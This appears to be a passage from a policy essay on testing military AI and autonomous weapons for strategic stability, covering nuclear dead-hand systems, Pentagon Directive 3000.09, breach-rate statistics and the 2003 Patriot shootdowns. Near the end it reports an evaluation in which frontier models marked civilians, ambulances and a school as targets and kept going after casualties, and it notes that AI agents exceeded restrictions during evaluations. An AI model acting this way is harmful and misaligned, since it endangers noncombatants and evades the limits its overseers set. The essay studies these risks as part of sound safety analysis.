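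The Federation would scale this scrutiny to the consequences, so a program that models how warheads age would face less of it than one that helps judge whether missiles are incoming. That is sensible, and the tests on tired operators are the most practical proposal so far for measuring human intervention. But all three groups of tests concern flaws in the AI or in how people use it. The Federation also warns in its memo that AI able to track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race, and a flawless tracking program would be the most alarming. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command at the time, told a 2024 conference that research must map the "cascading risks" of AI in nuclear decisions, a wider task than the tests would cover.

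The main obstacle to judging language models in ordinary military planning is a shortage of tests. For *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, CSIS searched a large online repository of research papers and found that the number of studies benchmarking language models, or scoring them on a standard set of tasks, grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% of the studies concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. CSIS proposes a Defense Benchmarking Suite built around "uplift" studies, which compare the results of a group that does a task with AI and a group that does it without. The trials would take place in wargames and simulations with several actors, poor communications and misleading information.

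CSIS presents the suite as a way to protect strategic stability by finding brittle models before they fail in a crisis. But the suite mainly measures uplift by decision time saved, errors avoided and reliability under uncertainty, which all concern effectiveness. A planning tool could score well on all three and still steer its users towards needlessly aggressive options. CSIS recognises this danger and wants benchmarks to reveal such biases too. It has already built one that tests language models on real international crises and records whether they lean towards escalation or cooperation. That benchmark is closer to a stability test than the uplift studies are, though it measures a model's advice and not what a government would do with it.

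RAND Europe's framework, by contrast, starts with states and their rivalries. The British defence and foreign ministries commissioned it in 2024, and Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, built it in a month from about 200 written sources and more than 50 interviews. For each country, they separate AI's effect on its strength, such as its economy and armed forces, from AI's effect on its ability to use that strength, which includes making strategy and sending signals. They then trace the consequences across areas ranging from alliances and peacetime competition to crisis, conventional war and nuclear war. They grade a risk as significant if it could put a country at a disadvantage short of open war, severe if it could do so in a conventional war, and catastrophic if it could threaten the country's existence.

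The team's priorities include AI's linked effects on escalation, the balance between attack and defence, and nuclear deterrence. The framework therefore covers what the component tests miss, but it identifies concerns without setting a standard that a drone could pass or fail. Black and colleagues also report "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects and treat their ranking as provisional. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) adds that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on how organisations, doctrine and culture interact with the technology. If so, a program that is stabilising in one force could be dangerous in another.

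### A measure for each criterion

A ministry that wanted to start testing now would need more specific metrics than RAND Europe's categories. The table lists one workable metric for each criterion, alongside the proposal it most resembles.

| Criterion | Measurable quantity | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorised limits | Actions outside the permitted area, time, targets or rules, per 1,000 simulated missions | Browne and Bailey |
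| Time to stop | Seconds from the start of an unwanted action to its actual end, including under jamming | Annett and Giordano |
| Resistance to cascading interactions | Average number of further automated actions that each automated action triggers | Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law |
| Preserved human intervention | Share of deliberately planted errors that operators catch before the result is irreversible | Federation of American Scientists |

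The measure for cascades is *R*, the average number of further actions that each action triggers, and it works like the reproduction number of a disease. If *R* stays constant and below 1, a chain that starts with one action contains 1/(1 − *R*) actions on average, which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the chain can keep growing until something outside it intervenes. A small change in how readily systems react can therefore greatly affect how far an incident spreads. *R* depends on both sides' systems, so a ministry would have to guess at its rival's software to estimate it.

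Evaluators can test human intervention by planting errors and checking whether operators notice that something is wrong and act on it in time. The length of the pause before a weapon fires would be simpler to measure, but a pause only gives operators the opportunity to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts that pause at a few seconds even for fast American air defences such as Aegis and Patriot.

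### Perception, nuclear forces and shared failures

A system could score perfectly on all four criteria and still make war more likely. For example, a program that finds a rival's missile submarines might search only where its commander allows, shut down at once when told, trigger no other machine and leave every decision to well-trained officers. But the rival relies on those submarines to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and the program gives it reason to doubt that they would survive one. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, extends the concern to autonomous conventional systems that threaten nuclear forces. This loss of confidence is the mechanism behind crisis instability, and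 none of the four criteria measures it.

The list also leaves out what a rival believes. Watson argues that deterrence depends on adversaries understanding who makes decisions, how those decisions are governed and who has the authority to escalate. The coastal state's neighbour knew none of this when its aircraft went down. A battery under close human supervision looks much the same on radar as one that fires by itself, so good scores reassure a rival only if it can see and believe them.

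Another omission is failures that hit many systems at once. A thousand drones might each pass a test of whether they stay within authorised limits while all acting on orders from the same compromised command server. Torges (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, warns that as machines replace soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, one hack, coup plotter or misaligned system could subvert a large part of a force. Torges suggests limiting how much of the force any one point of control can reach, as nuclear states already do.

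A ministry could add a measure for this last danger fairly easily because it knows how its own force is wired. Measuring the threat to a rival's deterrent is much harder. Whether the submarine-finding program is dangerous depends on how many submarines the rival has, where they patrol and what other nuclear forces it could fall back on. Testing the program more thoroughly would not reveal these facts. Fujimoto (2026) makes the related criticism that current AI safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models in military use will take account of strategic interactions between nations.

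## The case against scoring stability system by system

Some critics of scoring think the submarine-finding program is the normal case, not an exception. They see stability as a feature of the relationship between states, so they doubt that a single machine can have a stability score. Other critics think scoring is too lenient because it could lead officials to trade danger against usefulness. They want governments to forbid a few uses of AI outright, above all letting it decide on a nuclear launch.

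### One machine in two rivalries

A reconnaissance drone can calm a crisis by showing one government that its neighbour's tanks are still in their depots. If the same drone follows the neighbour's mobile nuclear missiles, the neighbour may fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. The drone's software and test results are the same in both cases. Its effect on stability depends on where its owner flies it, which weapons could use its pictures and how the neighbour protects its missiles.

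Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe similar double effects in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable. Precise long-range missiles can threaten a rival's nuclear forces, but they also let a leader who has been attacked retaliate without nuclear weapons. The roundtable's contributors are still mostly pessimistic about how new technologies will affect stability in the short to medium term.

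Nuclear doctrine can matter more than the quality of the software. Fixed land-based missiles are vulnerable to a first strike, so the United States has adopted a launch-on-warning posture. Trinkunas and Lin point out that a country relying on submarines and bombers could wait until nuclear weapons had verifiably landed. Two such countries could buy the same early-warning program, one that raises a convincing false alarm every 20 years. In the country that launches on warning, leaders might act on one such alarm in 100, making the yearly risk of a mistaken launch 1 in 2,000. In the country that waits for explosions, a false alarm would frighten leaders for half an hour but would not lead to a launch. A tester who examined only the program would score it the same in both countries.

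Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, another essay from the roundtable, gives reasons why the same systems could either help or harm stability. An uncrewed submarine with nuclear weapons could stay at sea for years, which would make a small nuclear power surer of being able to retaliate, but nobody would be aboard to use judgement in a crisis. Software that tracks mobile launchers could help an attacker destroy them, but the attacker would still have to find all the launchers at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Horowitz concedes that there is no empirical evidence yet to settle such arguments.

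Horowitz predicts that nuclear states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI the more confident they are that they could retaliate. Countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate. If so, the main harm from an American tracking program might arise in North Korea, where a frightened government could automate more of its launch procedure. American testers would never see the North Korean system that had become dangerous.

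It is also unclear whose stability a score would measure. In the TNSR podcast episode *Understanding Schelling's Nuclear Paradigms with Francis J. Gavin* (2026), Gavin sees a tension between mutual vulnerability and America's promises to defend its allies. A weapon that makes those promises more believable may reassure Estonia but alarm Russia.

A rival's fears can change quickly, too. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* follows how Russia's adversaries discussed four Russian weapons before and after their first use in Ukraine. According to TNSR's *Beyond the Hype* (2026), Patriot batteries intercepted the Kinzhal and Tsirkon, two missiles associated with hypersonic speed; the Oreshnik ballistic missile caused alarm but soon came to seem normal; and kits that turn bombs into guided glide bombs proved effective. Tracy concludes that combat use usually makes a new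 weapon look ordinary, though nuclear weapons are an exception. If AI weapons follow this pattern, a stability score based on a rival's fears could be out of date within months.

### Nuclear AI and ordinary software

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, apply the same reasoning to nuclear forces. They think AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces more resilient, or increase it through accidents and misplaced trust. One of their examples is Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s. Once someone activates it, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack. If they detect one and senior commanders send no signal within a set time, Perimeter passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Its designers wanted to give leaders more time, since a leader who is sure of retaliation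 has less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But the same design makes an accident more likely to end in nuclear war.

Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It was still working on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from cyberattack, but was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

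Stability is hard to score system by system because ordinary software can influence nuclear decisions. A president considering a nuclear strike would probably rely on intelligence that analysis software helped produce, and testers might never have examined that software as part of a nuclear system. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons create routes to nuclear escalation that the main risk-reduction efforts do not adequately address.

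### A threat that nobody can call off

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a case where being able to stop a machine might weaken its owner, even though preserved human intervention looks like the safest of the four criteria to apply everywhere.

A nuclear power struggles to make credible threats against another one, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. The target may expect the leader to relent at the last moment. Theorists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, provided that the other driver can still steer. An automated launch system could make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

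A modest change in the target's beliefs can have a large effect on what it does. Suppose a government values defending an ally at 20 and puts the harm from a nuclear strike on its own cities at 100. It should intervene as long as it thinks the chance of a strike is below 20%. If it puts the chance at 15% while the enemy leader can still relent, and at 27% once a machine controls the launch, then the switch to machine control would lead it to abandon the ally.

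Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this reasoning with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

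| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9%) | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
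| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Only the first experiment found that automation made the threat both more believable and more effective. It also used the strongest wording, telling people that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments. In their August article, they write without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but the results were less consistent than that.

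The MPs became more cautious without thinking a strike more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation has been tested, and questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how leaders would act in a crisis. The respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its target of this, which is the difficulty Horowitz saw in automating the Cuban blockade.

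The findings still create a problem for the criterion, because a state that wants to coerce its rivals gains leverage by giving up the ability to intervene and would regard a bad score as an advantage. A defender might reason the same way. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on its leadership. Giving up human control could therefore strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on who does it and why.

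Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, which are risky. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that it was malfunctioning, partly because it showed so few missiles. An automatic launcher connected to the same sensors might have fired. Hackers could also try to trigger such a launcher, and if two rivals both automated their threats, neither could back down. The threat also would not always work. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of respondents still supported defying Putin, and an automated system would carry out its threat if NATO did so.

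The criterion at least measures the right danger. A dead hand scores badly because nobody may be able to stop it, and it frightens its target for the same reason. But the experiments undermine the hope that governments will always want a good score out of self-interest.

### Scores tied to a scenario

Supporters of scoring can reply that they could grade a drone for a specific scenario rather than in the abstract. Effectiveness also depends on the opponent, as the interceptions of the Kinzhal showed, so militaries test weapons on a stated mission against a simulated enemy. A stability test could likewise specify the rival, both sides' launch postures, the crew's orders and what the rival can observe. The coastal battery might then pass for the wartime defence of the capital but fail for a peacetime patrol along a disputed boundary.

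Scoring systems one by one works well for facts that a ministry knows or controls. Trinkunas and Lin warn, for instance, that some satellites serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to hamper conventional forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Testers could check whether, and in which scenarios, a targeting program recommends attacking such satellites.

Testing a military AI system is less useful for predicting its effect on a rival's beliefs than for measuring its effectiveness. Testers can ask their own troops to play the enemy, but they cannot include the foreign cabinet whose reaction they need to predict. There is little data from real nuclear crises, so they would have to rely on simulations and wargames, which may repeat their designers' assumptions. The number of scenarios also grows quickly. Six rivals, three launch postures and three levels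 of operator trust make 54 scenarios, and an office that wanted to buy the system could choose the most favorable ones.

Some comparisons hold in nearly all of these scenarios. A battery that takes two seconds to stop is safer than one that takes 60 in almost any accidental engagement, whoever the neighbour is. The same is true of a drone that strays outside its permitted area less often. The argument that stability is relational is therefore a weak objection to scoring time to stop or authorised limits, which concern an owner's control over a machine. It is a much stronger objection to scoring cascading interactions, which also depend on the rival's software.

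### Uses that no score should permit

Depp and Scharre want the United States to commit to never building a dead hand. They also want it to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles that can return to base, such as drone bombers. A person who launches a nuclear missile has decided on a nuclear strike, but a government could send out a nuclear-armed drone merely as a signal, and would then depend on the drone's radio links and software until it returned. In 2017 a small US Army drone lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

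Congress has considered turning part of this policy into law. A bipartisan group of representatives introduced a bill in April 2023 to deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. A more reckless administration could not drop a law without going back to Congress.

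Scoring seems particularly unsuitable for a dead hand because nobody could measure the score that matters, its rate of mistaken launches. To show with 95% confidence that such a system launches by mistake less than once in 10,000 years, testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Simulated years count only if the simulation resembles a real attack. As Horowitz notes, engineers would also have to train an AI early-warning system on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks.

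The legal argument for a ban covers a wider range of weapons. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits attacks with weapons that their users cannot direct at a specific military objective. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot make these judgements, even if the weapon performs well on average. Artillery shells also miss, but gunners know roughly how far they scatter. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

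*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives technical reasons why machine learning makes such foresight difficult. A model's performance can fall sharply when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Developers who keep adjusting a model for temperate Europe may make it worse in the tropics without noticing, because they only partly understand how it makes decisions. Its performance may also degrade after deployment, so earlier test results may no longer apply months later.

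These problems do not make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The Harpy has hunted radars since the late 1980s with simple tracking functions that behave predictably. Predictability also depends on where a commander uses a weapon, since a program that reliably recognises warships on the open sea may be useless in a crowded harbour. Lawyers who want to ban unpredictable weapons therefore face some of the same difficulty as people who want to score weapons, because both judgments depend on circumstances.

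### Where a ban would begin

Any ban must define what it covers, which is difficult even for nuclear weapons. A law that only forbade machines to launch nuclear weapons by themselves might not cover Perimeter, the most famous "dead hand" system, because Perimeter leaves the last step to an officer. Depp and Scharre ask whether a person could simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or would first have to understand the data behind it. The wording of alerts also matters, because reporting that a missile is "preparing to launch" adds an interpretation that reporting "fueling" does not.

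Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, is another hard case. Horowitz considers it more a torpedo than a platform, which might put it outside a ban on recoverable vehicles. Depp and Scharre worry that Russia could in principle send such a weapon out on patrol.

Such cases do not defeat the ban, because its core is fairly easy to check. An inspector with access to the design can check whether a nuclear weapon could be launched without a person ordering that strike, and can do so without estimating how likely war is or what a rival believes. "Meaningful" control is harder to establish, since the inspector would need to know what the person understood and had time to do. To enforce that requirement, the ban needs something very like a score for human intervention.

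A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a score from the start, because someone has to decide how many errors are too many and under what conditions to count them. Definitions that avoid measurement have been criticised as too narrow or too broad. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* criticises one influential proposal for covering only systems that can expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations, which excludes most weapons now in service. Critics of the American definition say that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The paper's own test covers weapons that need machine learning to function, carry risks particular to machine learning and help to decide on lethal force. But the paper uses this test to select systems for closer oversight, not to ban them.

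A country that gave up automated launch would also need another way to deter a surprise attack. Depp and Scharre recommend strengthening the forces that would survive such an attack. Trinkunas and Lin suggest giving up land-based missiles and relying on submarines and bombers, which would remove much of the pressure to decide within minutes whether to launch. Either could replace a dead hand meant for defense, but neither would help a government that wants an automated threat to protect an invasion. Russia, the country in the experiment, has not joined the United States, Britain, France and China in publicly committing to human control of nuclear weapons.

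## Whether a system can be shown to stay within its authorised limits

Of the four criteria, staying within authorised limits is the best suited to testing one system at a time. A tester has to find out how often a weapon would act outside the area, time, targets or rules that its commander has set. Whether that is possible depends on how precisely the commander can state the limits and how rare a breach has to be.

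### Limits a machine can check

An area limit is usually a polygon on a map with a minimum and maximum altitude. A program can check whether a measured position falls within these stored boundaries, and it can check a time limit using only a clock.

Some classes of target are harder to identify than others. The Harpy detects radar signals, which its software can compare with known examples. An order to attack enemy trucks is harder to follow because the software must recognise a truck even when it is muddy and under a net, and must also determine whose it is. Image-recognition software can only estimate the answer.

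Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, are harder still. American rules let troops fire in self-defence on someone who shows hostile intent, meaning a threat to use force imminently, which no sensor can measure. A program can measure an aircraft's speed and heading and note that its pilot ignored a radio warning, but the reconnaissance aircraft that the coastal battery shot down might have looked just like a bomber in all three respects.

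| Limit | How a commander might write it | What a program can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | A polygon with altitude bounds | Measured position against stored coordinates | False navigation signals, outdated maps |
| Duration | A start time and an end time | A clock | The weapon is in mid-attack when time runs out |
| Target class | "Air-defence radars" or "armoured vehicles" | A signal or image against known examples | Decoys, civilian equipment, unfamiliar conditions |
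| Rules of engagement | "Fire only on a hostile act or hostile intent" | Substitutes such as speed, heading and radio silence | Innocent behaviour that matches the substitutes |

Even the easy checks depend on accurate data. The maps used for the Minab strike still showed the school as part of a military base. An area limit drawn from those maps would have included the school, so a weapon could have stayed within the limit and still hit it.

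An authorisation can also lapse because the situation has changed, even if its time limit has not passed. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones are still in the permitted area and can detect the right kind of vehicle, but if they start hunting single tanks, they are arguably no longer carrying out the commander's decision.

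According to Just Security, some weapons that could operate fully autonomously are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict their use. Its example is the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril says can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Testing the drone with this requirement in place would provide little evidence of how it behaves without it, and an army could drop the requirement without changing any code.

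### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. It aimed to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time that the causes it listed ranged from human error and coding mistakes to cyberattack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Michael Horowitz, who led the office responsible, called the Pentagon's January 2023 revision of the directive "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

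The central rule in the Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time.

Restraint is a sensible default, but a weapon that has lost its radio link cannot request input, so under that default it has to stop. Armies want autonomy largely for places where the enemy jams radio links. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets where radio control is impossible. A weapon built for such conditions will often have to either abort or continue without input. It also has to detect that it has crossed a limit, which it will not do if it has miscalculated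 its own position.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement depends on what commanders and operators meant to attack, so the coastal battery's shot would not count as one. Under that definition, a cabinet's wishes matter only if the commander receives them as orders. A weapon could therefore start a crisis while complying with the directive.

Testing must be realistic, with adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and must include a search for unexpected behaviour. In 2012 the Pentagon wrote that such measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated and kept to the intended time. The 2023 text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". This weaker promise is more honest, because no finite number of tests can guarantee how a complicated system will behave.

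The new wording refers to sufficient confidence, but the directive gives no figure for it. The directive makes one of the department's under secretaries responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which a programme manager in a hurry and a cautious tester could both claim to have done.

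Senior officials are supposed to settle such disagreements. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design keeps the weapon to the intended time and area and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised weapons that engage equipment to defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Most air-defence batteries guarding a base would probably be exempt, though they would still need ordinary testing.

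The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises as a loophole that survived from the 2012 version. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. An official said in August 2023 that reviews under the new version had begun, but the Pentagon would not discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell what evidence the reviewers accept, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

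The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a human in the loop. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A defence official nevertheless told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim is hard to reconcile with the directive, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human intervention and sets out how to approve them.

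Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason for a flexible policy, but the vagueness leaves testers with nothing to measure. The rule on time and area is much easier to test.

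NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. According to CSIS, the memorandum also requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon had still not released the update on 26 September, when the *Washington Post* published a story that Yu (2026) summarises for the South Korean broadcaster SBS in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. It is therefore unknown what the new version will say about limits, and the 2023 text remains the one to use. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

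A draft United Nations text required AI weapons to be "predictable and reliable" until American and Russian diplomats had the requirement deleted earlier in September. The *Post* noted that the deleted clauses resembled parts of the 2023 directive, which makes the deletion one hint of official thinking. But a government can reject an international rule and still keep a similar one for its own forces. Horowitz told NOTUS that the possible changes did not worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

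### How many clean trials are enough

Testers can quantify "sufficient confidence". Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of breaching its limits in any one engagement. The chance of seeing no breach in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a breach, a tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*.

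The coastal battery faced 50 drones in its trials. Even if it never fired outside its orders, the trials showed only that its breach rate was below 3/50, or 6%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a breach, or about 47,000 with one breach. At ten live trials a day, 30,000 would take more than eight years, so nearly all would have to be simulations.

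A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. A force that carried out 10,000 engagements a day would have one breach a day on average. The same rate would produce one or two breaches over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the weapon hits, since hitting the wrong truck matters much less than hitting a Chinese ship.

This formula doesn't account for knowledge of how the weapon works, which can reduce the testing a simple system needs. Designers understand a mechanical fuse and can test its parts, so they don't need to fire 30,000 shells to trust it. Such knowledge is less helpful for machine learning, because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. Using it properly would also take a well-funded test office, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by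 two-thirds.

### When a clean record stops predicting

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Either assumption may be wrong. Suppose testers run 300 situations 100 times each and see no breach in 30,000 runs. If the software behaves in nearly the same way each time a situation is repeated, the testers have only about 300 independent trials, and can claim only that the breach rate is below 1%.

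A change of environment can make test results even more misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drone breaches its limits once in 100,000 engagements in clear weather and once in 100 in fog. Testers in a desert see only clear weather, so the drone easily meets a standard of 1 in 10,000. The unchanged drone then goes to a coast where a tenth of its engagements are in fog. Its breach rate there is about 1 in 1,000, ten times what the standard allows.

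An adaptive enemy makes averages even less useful. A certain pattern of paint might confuse a targeting program once in a million random encounters, but an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every decoy. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that adversaries could also have a political motive to manipulate a hastily fielded autonomous weapon, since causing an accident could lead a host country to withdraw American basing or overflight rights. Testers would have to look for the worst input an intelligent opponent could find, and random trials are a poor way to do that.

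Software updates create a similar difficulty. The directive requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. It also requires checks that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. Both are good requirements, but a correction may introduce a new fault, and a clean record with the old version is only partial evidence about the new one. Repeating 30,000 trials within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models would mean running 1,000 a day.

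### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Something like this happened in the American-led invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 fighter over Iraq and killed the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar in the belief that an enemy radar had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

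British investigators found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The bomber did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its transponder had failed. The investigators thought the software's criteria were too broad, since they were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew lacked full communications with headquarters and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

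The battery stayed within its limits in a narrow sense, because the Tornado met the programmed criteria for a hostile missile. A tester who counted only departures from those criteria would have recorded no breach. But the criteria were too loose for that war, and only a test with many friendly aircraft, some with faulty transponders, would have revealed this.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that about 60 Patriot units operated alongside coalition aircraft that flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times, the two shootdowns amount to one mistake per million observations. Testers would have needed three million trials without a mistake to demonstrate that rate in advance.

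The record looks very different if each engagement counts as a trial. The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success, so friendly aircraft made up two of their eleven known targets. Both figures are correct, so a ministry that sets a maximum breach rate has to specify what counts as a trial. For a system that monitors crowded skies in peacetime, when it should shoot at almost nothing, even one mistake per million observations could mean that most of its shots are mistakes.

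### General-purpose models as target finders

Patriot's software applied fixed criteria that investigators could read afterwards, but the general-purpose models that now help with targeting have no such criteria. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, tested how such models behave when asked to pick out people and targets in images.

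The test had three tasks. For the first, Vals AI built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. The scene had almost 200 camera views, and models marked targets in images from attack, bomber and observer drones. In the second task, models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible below the drone. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result. In the third task, models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of the area in Minab where the school stands beside a military complex.

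In the drone images, models often targeted civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many also marked the Minab school. In the survey, most models continued after seeing casualties. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports.

These results do not give a breach rate for any military system. Most of the drone scenes were artificial, and Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance under US military procedures. An armed force would presumably give a model narrower instructions and have people check its answers. The test is better evidence of where limits are likely to fail. Every ambulance in the scene was inside the permitted area on the map, so a geographic limit could not protect it and the model had to identify the target class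 correctly. Several developers and evaluators also reported in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded restrictions during evaluations, which is a reason not to treat a written instruction to a model as an enforced limit.

### Run-time checks and formal proofs

Engineers can reduce testing by taking the final decision away from the most complicated part of the weapon. A run-time check is a small, separate program that examines each action just before it happens and blocks any that would break a limit. Suppose the targeting software alone would fire outside its area once in 1,000 engagements, and the checker misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, the weapon fires outside its area once in a million engagements. Showing that directly would take three million trials of the whole weapon without a failure, while showing that each part fails less than once in 1,000 takes about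 3,000 such trials per part.

The benefit of a separate checker disappears if the same cause defeats both the checker and the targeting software. If a false satellite signal makes the targeting software place the weapon inside the authorised area, the checker will make the same error unless it has an independent way to determine the weapon's position. Blocking an action also helps only if the weapon can still stop safely, which is easier for a drone that can turn back than for a missile seconds from impact.

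A formal proof can establish more than any number of trials because it shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including those no tester would think of. For the coastal battery, engineers might prove that the launch signal can never switch on while the target's measured position is outside a given polygon. Formal proof works best for short programs with exact specifications, so it suits the checker much better than the targeting software.

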